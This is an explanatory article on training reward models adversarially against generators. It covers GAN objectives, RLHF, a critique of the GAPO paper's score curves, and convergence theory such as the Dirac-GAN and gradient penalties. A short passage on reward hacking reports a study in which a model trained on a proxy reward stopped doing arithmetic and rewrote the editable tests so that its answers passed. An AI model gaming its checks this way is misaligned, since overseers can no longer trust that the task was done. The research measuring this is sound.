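# Reward models trained against a generator: how their scores converge, why they spread, and how training degenerates

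## How a reward model is trained against a generator

A generator is a model that produces outputs such as sentences, images, music or the movements of a simulated robot. A reward model is a second model, usually also a neural network, that gives each output a numerical score. Training adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher. Developers use a reward model when nobody can write down a formula for a good output but examples or human judgements are available. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for the designer's intended objective, and much of what goes wrong in this kind of training comes from differences between the proxy and that objective. Reinforcement learning researchers call the generator a policy, and researchers who work on generative adversarial networks (GANs) call the reward model a discriminator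 or critic.

Developers ordinarily train the reward model first and then keep it fixed while they train the generator. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three steps of the standard example, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it and fit a reward model to judgements about which answer in each pair is better. Finally, they train a copy of the fine-tuned model, the generator, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model learned from the fine-tuned model's answers, its scores become extrapolations as the generator drifts towards answers of a different kind. Training for high scores then tends to favour answers that the reward model overrates.

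In adversarial training, the reward model is updated along with the generator. The developer collects reference outputs, such as human-written text, and repeatedly retrains the reward model to score them high and the generator's latest outputs low. A trick the generator has learned will be common in its outputs and rare in the reference set, so the retrained (or "online") reward model can penalize it. For example, in *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to fix bugs in Python programs. A fix that passed the unit tests received a reward equal to the reward model's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it, and a fix that failed received nothing.

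### The objective, and the best possible reward model

The scheme comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of output $x$ in the reference distribution, $q(x)$ for its probability under the generator, and $D(x)$ for the reward model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that $x$ came from the reference set. Both models train on one quantity:

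$$\min_q \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

The reward model's updates increase this quantity by moving $D$ towards 1 on reference outputs and towards 0 on generated ones. The generator can't affect the average over $p$, so its updates can only decrease the quantity by shifting towards outputs with a high $D$.

Running the inner maximisation to completion would take too much computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated $k$ updates of the reward model with one of the generator, and used $k=1$ in their experiments. They also recommended training the generator to maximise $\log D$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D)$. Early in training, $D$ is close to 0 on everything the generator produces, and $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat there. Maximising $\log D$ gives the generator a much stronger gradient at this stage and keeps the same fixed point.

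Now hold the generator still and let the reward model train to perfection. The problem splits up by output: for each $x$, the best $D(x)$ maximises $p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$. Setting the derivative $p/D - q/(1-D)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

A perfect reward model measures relative frequency, not quality, so a good output scores badly if the generator produces it too often.

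Suppose a task has only three possible outputs, A, B and C. Early in training, the generator produces C far too often, but it later improves.

| Output | $p$ | $q$, early | $D^*$, early | $q$, later | $D^*$, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Mean score of generated outputs | | | 0.32 | | 0.49 |

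C makes up a fifth of the reference outputs, so there is nothing wrong with it, but it scores 0.20 at first. The mean score rises from 0.32 to 0.49 as the generator improves, though not necessarily smoothly. If the generator moves to its later mix before the early reward model is retrained, the mean jumps to 0.62. Retraining the reward model then lowers the mean to 0.49, even though the generator has not become worse.

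When $q$ equals $p$, $D^*$ is 1/2 for every output. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only global optimum if both models have unlimited capacity, but their proof doesn't show that real training reaches it. The formula also implies that, with equal numbers of reference and generated examples, a perfect reward model never gives the generated ones a mean $D$ above 1/2. A higher mean is a sign that the reward model is lagging behind the generator or is a poor classifier.

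### Why text needs reinforcement learning

An image generator can use the reward model's gradient directly. The gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the score, and backpropagation carries it through to the generator's weights. This doesn't work for text, because a language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one, and no token is "cat" moved slightly towards "dog". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) made this argument in *SeqGAN* and instead treated the generator as a reinforcement learning policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is $D$ for the finished sequence. To score an unfinished sequence, they had a copy of the generator complete it several times and averaged the scores.

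The update itself is a policy gradient. It needs only sampled outputs and their scores:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[(r(x)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the generator's weights, $r(x)$ is the score and $b$ is a baseline, often the mean score of the batch. The original SeqGAN update has no baseline, but subtracting one reduces noise. The update makes outputs that score above the baseline more probable and the rest less probable. With the early numbers in the table, A scores about 0.5 above the mean, B about 0.4 above and C about 0.1 below, so the update moves probability from C to A and B.

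Under this formula, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the average update, so the generator learns from differences between scores, not from the height of the score curve. An output's score has no effect if the generator never samples that output, so once B has vanished from the samples, even a perfect score cannot make it reappear.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a starting model $\pi_0$, typically the fine-tuned model from which training began:

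$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(q(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over the generator's outputs. It is zero when the generator $q$ and the starting model $\pi_0$ agree, and it grows as the generator favours outputs that the starting model rarely produced. For a frozen reward model, the best generator gives each output weight $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. If the early generator is the starting model and the early scores are frozen, the optimum with $\beta = 1$ is 0.16, 0.15 and 0.69 for A, B and C, which is close to the starting model. With $\beta = 0.2$ it is 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which is close to the reference proportions only by coincidence. With no penalty, the generator ends up producing only A. The penalty can therefore flatten a score curve on its own, because past some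 point any further gain in score is smaller than the added penalty. Damani and colleagues use a KL penalty alongside their online reward model, with a default strength of 0.001 in story writing.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers in robotics and control began using online classifiers as rewards about a decade ago. They wanted to train a policy to imitate an expert from recordings, with no reward supplied. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then training the policy on it. This is slow because many of its algorithms run a whole reinforcement learning problem inside each step of the inference.

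Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), removed the inner loop. They alternated one gradient step on a classifier, which separates the policy's state–action pairs from the expert's, with one policy step that a KL limit kept small. On their harder simulated bodies, the policies reached at least 70% of expert performance at almost every dataset size. They could measure this because each task came with a true cost function that neither the policy nor the classifier had trained on. Their labels are the reverse of those in later work, so $D$ is high for the learner and the policy trains to lower it.

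In the same year Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that the resemblance to GANs can be made exact. One version of inverse reinforcement learning, the maximum-entropy version, assumes that the expert produces $x$ with probability $e^{R(x)}/Z$, where $R$ is the unknown reward and $Z$ a normalising constant. If the generator's own probability $q(x)$ is computable, as it is for a language model, one can build it into the classifier:

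$$D(x) = \frac{e^{R(x)}/Z}{e^{R(x)}/Z + q(x)}$$

Only $R$ and $Z$ are left to learn, and their best values reproduce $p$ whatever the generator does. Finn and colleagues suggest that this fixed target may make training considerably more stable. $R$ can also still rank outputs after training has fully succeeded, when a plain classifier would score every output 1/2. SeqGAN and the 2026 bug-fixing system both use the plain classifier.

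### What a score curve can and cannot tell

The usual plot shows the online reward model's mean score on the generator's latest outputs. Both models change during training, so a rise can mean that the generator has improved or that the reward model has become more lenient, and the plot doesn't show which. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which applies the method to musical accompaniment, reports that the constant updates to the reward model also destabilise optimisation.

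The heights of reward curves can't be compared between papers either, because researchers turn $D$ into a reward in different ways. SeqGAN uses $D$ itself and the music system uses $-\log(1-D)$, so a reward model stuck at 1/2 is plotted as 0.50 in one and 0.69 in the other. Damani and colleagues multiply $D$ by a pass-or-fail correctness score, so the total also depends on the pass rate.

Papers also plot two other curves. One is the reward model's accuracy at telling reference outputs from generated ones, where 50% is guessing. The other is an outside measure of quality, which neither the reward model nor the generator trains on. The three-output example shows why all three curves are useful. Its outside measure is the distance between $p$ and $q$, which is half the sum of their absolute differences.

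| Situation | Mean score | Accuracy | Distance from $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early generator, perfect reward model | 0.32 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Later generator, perfect reward model | 0.49 | 55% | 0.1 |
| Early generator, reward model that gives 1/2 to everything | 0.50 | 50% | 0.6 |

The bottom row is a failure, yet its score and accuracy look slightly better than those of the success above it. Weng (2019) complains in *From GAN to WGAN* that GAN training in general has no good indicator of progress or of when to stop. In real tasks $p$ is rarely known, so researchers measure against substitutes. Some research on human feedback replaces the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. The generator never trains directly on the gold model's scores, but the ordinary reward model learns from its judgements, so the gold model is only partly an outside measure.

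### Terms for how training ends

A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which the score stops changing, whatever the cause. The generator may have matched the reference distribution, the KL penalty may have balanced the reward, or the reward model may have lost its ability to tell outputs apart. The reward model may also have become so good that every generated output scores close to 0, which leaves no differences for the generator to learn from. *Equilibrium* is a stronger condition, in which neither the generator nor the reward model can improve its own objective by changing alone. *Score spread*, or stratification, is the separation of score curves into distinct final levels, either across reward models or across runs. When runs differ only in their random seed, the spread shows how much of a result is due to chance.

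*Mode collapse* means that the generator produces only a few kinds of output and drops the rest of the reference distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that it can result from training the generator too long without updating the reward model, and called it "the Helvetica scenario". In the example, a generator fully trained against the frozen early scores produces only A, which scores 0.83. Retraining the reward model then lowers A's score to 0.33 and raises B's and C's to 1.00. If the generator still gives B a little probability and then shifts entirely to B, the next retraining lowers B's score to 0.23 and raises A's to 1.00. This pattern, in which the generator and reward model keep returning to earlier strategies and never settle, is called *cycling*.

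*Reward hacking* is a rise in the score without a rise in the quality that the score should measure. Damani and colleagues quantify it in an arithmetic task where the model can also edit the file that tests its answer. Their proxy reward runs the answer against the copy of the tests that the model can edit, and their gold reward runs it against the original. The hacking rate is the average gap between the two rewards. A generator trained on the proxy reward alone stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the tests instead.

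A *degenerate solution* is a state in which training has settled, or keeps repeating, without the generator doing the intended task. The term covers a collapsed generator, a permanent cycle and an entrenched hack. It does not cover every loss of variety. A bug-fixer that writes only one style of correct patch has lost part of the reference distribution, but it still fixes bugs.

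## The GAPO run: scores that rise, level off and spread

In *GAPO*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to follow constraints in prompts, using an online reward model. In their published curves, the scores began near zero, climbed, and levelled off at final values between 0.2 and 0.95. Gu and colleagues took this as evidence that the training was balanced and had avoided degenerate solutions. Their final generator does its task well, but the curves are poor evidence for either claim.

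### How the training works

Most of the experiments on Generative Adversarial Policy Optimization (GAPO) concern product descriptions. For one prompt, the model has to write about 50 words on a pet backpack in a proud tone, using all seven listed facts and adding no others. The facts include that the backpack weighs 750 grams and suits small parrots.

Gu and colleagues paired one response with two prompts, instead of comparing two responses to one prompt. The response satisfied the original prompt but not the second, in which they had changed or added a constraint. For the backpack, changing the weight in the prompt to 900 grams would be enough. Because the response is identical in both pairs, the reward model can't use writing quality to tell them apart and has to learn to check the response against the prompt. Gu and colleagues call this "preferential prompt" data.

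GPT-4 generated the reference descriptions, which cover 201 product categories, and humans checked them. A second set of experiments used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as a word limit or a required keyword, where a program can check whether a response follows them. Gu and colleagues trained on 432 IFEval prompts and tested on 108.

The generator was Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The reward model was a Longformer, which has only 0.4 billion parameters and reads text in both directions. Qwen reads only from left to right, and Gu and colleagues argue that this limits its ability to detect mismatches between a prompt and a response.

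Training starts with a warm-up, during which only the reward model learns. It trains on reference responses, with label 1 when the prompt is the original and label 0 when the prompt is the altered one. In the adversarial phase, the two models take turns. When it is the reward model's turn, the generator answers a batch of original prompts, and its answers go into the training data with label 0:

| Prompt | Response | Label |
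|---|---|---|
| Original | Reference | 1 |
| Altered | Reference | 0 |
| Original | Generated | 0 |

On the generator's turn, the reward model stays fixed and the generator takes a step of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of policy gradient that limits how far one update can move the generator. The baseline comes from a third network that predicts future reward. Gu and colleagues call this network, not the reward model, the critic. They apply a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01.

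A generated description gets label 0 even if it satisfies every constraint. The adversarial phase therefore trains the reward model to detect both whether a response fits its prompt and whether it came from the reference set or from Qwen. A flawless description in a style that GPT-4 rarely uses should score low.

### Results against a frozen reward model

The main baseline was ordinary PPO, with a reward model that Gu and colleagues trained beforehand and froze. They also report results for the original Qwen model and a version fine-tuned on the reference responses. All figures below are percentages or scores out of 100, and all except those in the IFEval column are for product descriptions.

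| Generator | IFEval | Longformer (base) | Longformer (large) | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no further training | 57.8 | 61.4 | 52.3 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.3 | 70.1 | 59.8 | 82.6 | 80.3 | 60 |
| PPO, frozen reward model | 75.6 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 86.4 | 81 |
| GAPO | 83.9 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 89 |

The Longformer columns come from evaluators that Gu and colleagues tuned on 3,000 preference pairs. These evaluators share an architecture and a type of training data with GAPO's reward model, so they may also make the same errors. A generator that had learned to exploit those errors would score well on both. GPT-4o, which has no such connection to GAPO, puts it only 0.5 points ahead of PPO, while the base Longformer puts it 6.0 points ahead.

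The human ratings are better evidence. Three experts gave a description 1 if it included every fact and added nothing, and 0 otherwise, and GAPO led by eight points. Gu and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from the test set but don't make clear whether the experts rated 1,000 descriptions per model or 1,000 in total. With 1,000 per model, the lead is about five standard errors, far more than sampling chance would explain. If the experts instead divided 1,000 descriptions among the ten set-ups compared, it is only about 1.6 standard errors.

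IFEval is the cleanest external measure here because a program checks the answers, but it is small. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 180 instructions, of which GAPO followed 151 correctly, the fine-tuned model 141 and PPO 136. GAPO's lead over PPO is about two standard errors, and its lead over plain fine-tuning is less than one and a half standard errors.

The comparison between PPO and GAPO may also change two things at once. Gu and colleagues list Qwen-2.5-7B as the reward model for PPO and the 0.4-billion-parameter Longformer for GAPO, but elsewhere they group PPO with the "encoder-based" methods, which would suggest a Longformer. If the list is right, GAPO's advantage could come from retraining the reward model, from using a different kind of reward model, or from both. A PPO run against a frozen Longformer would separate the two effects, but they don't clearly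 report one.

They did repeat the comparison with different amounts and kinds of data. The scores are again from a Longformer evaluator.

| Training data | Method | 2,000 samples | 4,000 samples | 6,600 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | PPO | 61.8 | 72.4 | 78.5 |
| Pairs of responses | GAPO | 63.3 | 74.4 | 82.9 |
| Pairs of prompts | PPO | 68.5 | 75.1 | 89.4 |
| Pairs of prompts | GAPO | 70.6 | 81.3 | 95.4 |

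GAPO is ahead in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 6.2 points. One lucky seed would not produce that, although the comparisons share an evaluator and probably much of their data. Switching from response pairs to prompt pairs matters more than switching from PPO to GAPO. At the largest size, using prompt pairs adds 12.5 points to GAPO's score and 10.9 to PPO's.

So GAPO probably produces a better generator than the PPO baseline, though the experiments don't fully separate the reasons. We can infer little from this about how the two models interacted during training, which the curves are supposed to show.

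### The curves

Gu and colleagues plot scores for generated responses at the warm-up (W) and at fifteen adversarial stages (A1 to A15). Every reward model gives scores near zero at W. The highest curve reaches 0.6 by A7 and settles at about 0.95 after A12, while the others settle at lower scores, down to 0.2.

Gu and colleagues infer a "balanced adversarial training dynamic" from the plateaus and the spread of final scores, in which the generator and the reward models all learned the constraints without falling into degenerate solutions. They cite earlier work on such failures in GANs, including a large 2018 comparison by Lucic and colleagues.

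Balance should mean that neither model is far ahead of the other, since a large lead on either side deprives the generator of useful guidance. We can use the formula for the best possible reward model to check whether 0.95 is compatible with balance.

### An upper limit on the average score

With equal numbers of reference and generated examples, as noted earlier, a perfect reward model gives the generated ones an average of at most 1/2. Suppose instead that the training data has $w$ reference examples for each generated one. With $p$ and $q$ now standing for the probabilities of responses to a given prompt, the best possible reward model is

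$$D^*(x) = \frac{w\,p(x)}{w\,p(x)+q(x)} = \frac{w\,t}{1+w\,t}, \qquad t = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The ratio $t$ measures how much more common a response is in the reference set than among the generator's outputs. As $t$ grows, $D^*$ rises more and more slowly, so it is a concave function of $t$. The average value of any concave function is at most its value at the average input (Jensen's inequality).

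The average of $t$ over the generator's outputs is easy to find. Each response contributes $q(x)\cdot p(x)/q(x) = p(x)$, so the average is the total reference probability of everything the generator can produce, which is at most 1. Writing $f(t)$ for $wt/(1+wt)$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[D^*(x)] \;\le\; f\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[t]\big) \;\le\; f(1) \;=\; \frac{w}{w+1}$$

This limit holds for every prompt, so it also holds for the average over prompts. The average reaches it only when the generator matches the reference distribution exactly.

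In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, doubling the weight of the reference examples raises the mean score from 0.32 to 0.44 for the early generator and from 0.49 to 0.66 for the later one. The later generator comes close to the $w=2$ limit of 0.67 because it nearly matches the reference proportions.

GAPO's altered prompts do not raise the limit. They are different prompts, so their examples do not affect the best score for a response to an original prompt. If an altered prompt matched another original prompt, the extra 0 labels would only lower that score.

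But the altered prompts could affect $w$. Gu and colleagues say they used "balanced sampling" but don't define it. If they sampled the three kinds of example equally often, $w$ is 1 and the limit is 0.5. If they sampled positives as often as both kinds of negative together, $w$ is 2 and the limit is about 0.67. Their settings also include a "classifier generator ratio" of 0.5, which they don't explain. An average of 0.95 would need $w$ to be at least 19, or nineteen reference responses for every generated one, and nothing in the paper suggests that.

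A reward model that gave generated responses an average score of 0.95 would have a higher loss on original prompts than a model that ignored its input and always output the same value. The training loss on a generated response is $-\log(1-D)$, so if $D$ averages 0.95 on those responses, the average loss on them is at least $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0. Even if the reward model had zero loss on the reference responses, its overall loss with equal weights would be at least about 1.5, compared with 0.69 for a model that always output 1/2. With $w=2$, the figures are 1.0 for the reward model and 0.64 for the best constant output.

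If the top curve belongs to a reward model that was still in training, that model had fallen far behind the generator. It gives 0.95 to examples labeled 0, which makes it the worst classifier of the group, although Gu and colleagues call it the "top-performing model". A curve that settled near 0.5 or 0.67 would fit a balanced outcome much better. One that settled at 0.2 would suggest that the reward model could still distinguish most generated responses from reference ones.

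### Which reward models the curves belong to

The limit applies only to a reward model that has trained on the generator's current outputs. A frozen evaluator can give any average up to 1. It is unclear which kind produced the plotted scores, because Gu and colleagues refer to "different Reward Models" without explaining in the text or the caption how they differ, or which of the two datasets the scores come from.

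Some details hint that the curves come from frozen evaluators. Gu and colleagues write that reward models acted as automated evaluators during adversarial training, and identify them as the Longformers tuned on 3,000 pairs. The base version scores the finished GAPO generator at 95.4, very close to the top curve's final 0.95.

The start of the curves is evidence against this. The same evaluator gives Qwen 61.4 before any training, and the large version gives it 52.3. The generator doesn't change during the warm-up, so a curve from either evaluator should start at roughly 0.5 to 0.6, but these start near zero. The low end of the spread, around 20, doesn't fit either, because the GAPO generators trained on smaller or different datasets score between 63.3 and 82.9 on this kind of evaluator.

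The near-zero start is also odd for an online reward model. By the end of the warm-up, it has trained on about 3,300 reference responses with original and altered prompts, but not on any generated text. The evaluators had nearly the same training, so its scores should be similar to theirs, especially as the human raters found that 45% of Qwen's initial descriptions met every constraint. Near-zero scores would make more sense just after the reward model first trains on generated responses, when Qwen's style is still easy to recognise. Perhaps Gu and colleagues took the first measurement then, but they don't confirm this.

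The match at 95.4 is therefore only a hint, but neither reading of the top curve shows that the generator and reward model were balanced. If the curve shows scores from an online reward model, 0.95 is too high for a balanced contest. If it shows scores from a frozen evaluator, it tracks how well the generator satisfies a fixed standard, as a curve from ordinary PPO would, and doesn't show whether the online reward model was keeping up with the generator.

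The spread is just as hard to interpret. If all the reward models scored the same generator's responses, then two of them differ by 0.75 on average in their scores for the same texts, and it is hard to see how both could have learned the constraints well. If each reward model had its own run and generator, the low curves could come from weak generators, from reward models that were unusually good at recognising generated text, or from unlucky seeds. Distinguishing between these causes would take an outside measure for each run, and Gu and colleagues do not link the lower curves to any such measure.

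### Other ways to get a flat curve

Even without the upper limit, the plateau would be weak evidence. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the top curve had almost no room to rise after reaching 0.95 and had to flatten whatever the two models were doing. Learning also slows near the top of the scale, because when the average is 0.95, at most a tenth of responses can score below 0.5, which leaves the generator few large differences to learn from.

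The timing of the measurements matters too. In the earlier example of cycling, where the generator flips between A and B, one could record the scores at two points in each round:

| Round | Generator produces | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only A | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Only B | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Only A | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Only B | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Someone who recorded the score only before each retraining would see it rise from 0.83 to 1.00 and stay there, and could mistake a permanent cycle for convergence. The scores can exceed the limit of 0.5 because the reward model has not yet trained on the generator's latest outputs. Gu and colleagues don't state when in each stage they measured the scores. Nothing suggests that GAPO cycled in this way, but a high, flat curve doesn't rule it out.

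The plateau is also short. The highest curve settles after A12, and the plot ends at A15. That leaves three more rounds if a stage includes a turn for each model, or one or two if a stage is a single turn. Gu and colleagues report no later stages, so their results would not show slow drift or a late collapse.

### Evidence on degenerate solutions

The finished generator's outputs are the best evidence that the run did not end in a degenerate solution. Human raters found that 89% of its product descriptions contained every fact in the prompt and nothing extra. The facts differ from product to product, so the generator cannot have been repeating one response. The IFEval result, which covers a different kind of instruction, supports the same conclusion.

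The generator may still have a milder form of mode collapse. It could use the same sentence pattern for every product, fill in the facts, and still earn full marks from the raters. Gu and colleagues do not measure how varied its outputs are. They also report using a temperature of zero, which makes a language model pick the most probable token at every step. Each prompt then yields a single response, which doesn't show whether the generator has lost the ability to write others.

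They also don't report repeated runs with different seeds, or the scores that the reward models gave to reference responses during training. The reference scores would have been especially useful for interpreting the top curve. If reference and generated responses both scored 0.95, the reward model had stopped distinguishing between them. If the reference responses scored much lower, it had come to score generated responses above reference ones.

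Gu and colleagues discuss two limits of the method. It needs much more computing power than ordinary preference training, because the generator, the reward model and the critic all train together. It also works best when the base model is already competent, because incoherent responses can spoil the reward model's training. They don't explain how, but one likely cause is that the reward model learns to score responses on whether their sentences are broken, and no longer on whether they meet the constraints. Every generated response would then score close to zero whether or not it followed the prompt, and the generator would get almost no guidance on the constraints.

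## Theory: when the two players settle and when they do not

Adversarial training settles at its equilibrium under ideal conditions. Under more realistic ones, the generator and the reward model can circle the equilibrium forever, stall far from it, or have no equilibrium to reach. This makes the flat curves in the GAPO paper weaker evidence of balance.

### The ideal result and its assumptions

With unlimited capacity, the only optimum is where the generator matches the reference distribution and the best reward model gives every output 1/2. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this optimum if each round fully optimizes the reward model before improving the generator against it.

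Developers rarely meet these conditions. They usually give the reward model only a few updates per round and train it on a limited sample of reference outputs. Their generator may be unable to match the reference distribution. The proof also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each output separately, whereas changing a neural network's weights affects many outputs at once. Goodfellow notes in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the convergence result depends on convexity (roughly, a bowl-shaped objective with no false minima), so it does not apply when training adjusts a network's weights.

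*A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) gives the precise version of this result, in which $D$ equals 1/2 "almost everywhere" under the reference distribution. Outputs that never occur in that distribution could have other scores, and a slope in the scores towards those outputs can pull the generator away from the optimum.

### A game with two numbers

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces a tiny game, the Dirac-GAN, in which this happens. The game is named after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point.

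Outputs are single numbers, and every reference output is 0. The generator has one parameter, $\theta$, and always produces the number $\theta$. The reward model also has one parameter, $\psi$, and gives output $x$ the score $\psi x$, which can be negative. Reference outputs always score 0, so the reward model can only separate the two by lowering the score of the generated output. In the simplest version, that score is the whole objective:

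$$L = \psi\theta$$

The generator's updates raise $L$ and the reward model's updates lower it. The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, because at any other point at least one of them can improve. (Mescheder and colleagues use the opposite sign for the score, which gives a mirror image of the same path.)

If both models update simultaneously with step size $h$, then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + h\psi_t, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t - h\theta_t$$

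Squaring and adding these gives $\theta_{t+1}^2+\psi_{t+1}^2 = (1+h^2)(\theta_t^2+\psi_t^2)$. With $h=0.1$, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 at each step. A run that starts with the generator at 1 and a flat reward model goes as follows:

| Step | Generator's output $\theta$ | Reward model's slope $\psi$ | Score $\psi\theta$ | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
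| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.73 | −0.74 | −0.54 | 1.08 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| 24 | −0.82 | −0.77 | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −1.41 | 0.85 | −1.20 | 2.70 |

By step 16 the generator is almost exactly right, but the reward model's slope is near its steepest, so the next updates carry the generator past 0. At step 24 the generator is 0.82 away from the reference output, but the generated output scores higher than the reference, at 0.63.

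A smaller step size slows the outward spiral without reversing it. Even with infinitely small steps, the two parameters travel around a circle and never approach its centre. If the models take turns updating, as they usually do in practice, the path closes into a loop that repeats about every 63 rounds when $h=0.1$. The original GAN objective rotates in the same way near the equilibrium, at half the speed. Goodfellow's recommended alternative, in which the generator maximises $\log D$, converges with infinitely small steps, but Mescheder and colleagues describe the rate as extremely slow.

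### Gradient penalties and unequal learning rates

The rotation persists because nothing flattens the reward model when the generator reaches the right answer. A gradient penalty does this by subtracting $\gamma\psi^2/2$ from the reward model's objective, so that steep slopes carry a cost. With $\gamma=1$ and $h=0.1$, one simultaneous step becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta_{t+1}\\ \psi_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.1\\ -0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta_t\\ \psi_t\end{pmatrix}$$

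Each step applies this matrix again, so the game converges if all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. Complex eigenvalues make the path rotate. Without the penalty, the eigenvalues are $1\pm0.1i$, with absolute value 1.005. With the penalty, they are about $0.95\pm0.087i$, with absolute value 0.954, so the squared distance is multiplied by 0.91 per step on average.

| Set-up | Largest absolute eigenvalue | Squared distance after 100 steps |
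|---|---|---|
| No penalty, simultaneous steps | 1.005 | 2.7 |
| No penalty, alternating steps | 1.000 | between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Penalty 1, simultaneous steps | 0.954 | 0.00006 |
| Penalty 2, simultaneous steps | 0.900 | 0.0000002 |
| Penalty 10, simultaneous steps | 0.990 | 0.14 |

The rotation disappears at a penalty strength of 2. A much stronger penalty keeps the reward model so flat that the generator hardly moves, and someone watching the score could mistake this slow drift for a plateau.

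For larger models, Mescheder and colleagues proposed a penalty called R1, the average squared slope of the reward model at reference outputs:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

A companion penalty, R2, takes the average over generated outputs instead. In the two-number game, both reduce to $\gamma\psi^2/2$.

They proved that gradient training with either penalty converges, and that the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The result is local, covering only runs that start close enough to the equilibrium and use small enough learning rates. It also requires a generator that can match the reference distribution exactly and a reward model that can detect any small departure from it. The remaining conditions concern the smoothness and curvature of the objective.

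Another approach, two-time-scale updates, was proposed for GANs by Heusel and colleagues in 2017 and gives the generator and the reward model different learning rates. In the two-number game without a penalty, if the generator's step size is $a$ and the reward model's is $b$, the quantity $b\theta^2+a\psi^2$ grows by a factor of $1+ab$ per step. The players therefore spiral outwards just as fast with step sizes of 0.02 and 0.5 as they do when both step sizes are 0.1. Mescheder and colleagues also found that two-time-scale updates did not make the unpenalised game converge.

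This is consistent with the proof by Heusel and colleagues, which assumes that the best reward model changes continuously as the generator changes. Without the penalty, there is no best reward model here unless $\theta=0$, since a steeper slope always lowers the generated output's score further. Adding the penalty creates one, at $\psi=-\theta/\gamma$. A faster learning rate then helps by keeping the reward model close to this value, so each generator step changes $\theta$ by about $-a\theta/\gamma$ and moves it steadily towards 0.

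### Games with no equilibrium

If a generator can match the reference distribution exactly, an equilibrium exists in which the reward model gives every output the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that if the generator can't match it exactly, there may be no equilibrium.

In Farnia and Ozdaglar's main example, the reference outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma>1$ in every direction. The generator applies a linear transformation and a shift to standard normal noise, constrained so that its outputs have standard deviation at most 1. In this setup, the original GAN game has no equilibrium if the reward model is unrestricted and the noise has as many dimensions as the outputs. Farnia and Ozdaglar also proved similar results for two versions of the Wasserstein GAN, but the result for one version covers only one-dimensional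 outputs.

A one-dimensional case with $\sigma=2$ shows why. Suppose the generator is correctly centred at 0 and has its maximum width, 1. It rarely produces extreme values, so the best reward model scores them highly, giving 0.94 at $x=3$ but only 0.33 at $x=0$. The generator can't widen, but it can raise its mean score from 0.42 to 0.86 by moving its centre to 3, even though only about 7% of reference outputs lie above 3. Retraining the reward model then lowers the scores around 3, and the generator can gain by moving again.

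Imperfect generators don't always have this problem. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's reversed example, where $\sigma<1$ and the generator cannot be narrower than 1, the Wasserstein versions do have an equilibrium. The generator in the first example fails partly because it can only produce a single bell curve, so it cannot shift left half the time and right the other half. A language model can represent such mixtures much more easily, so the theorem is probably less of a concern for text.

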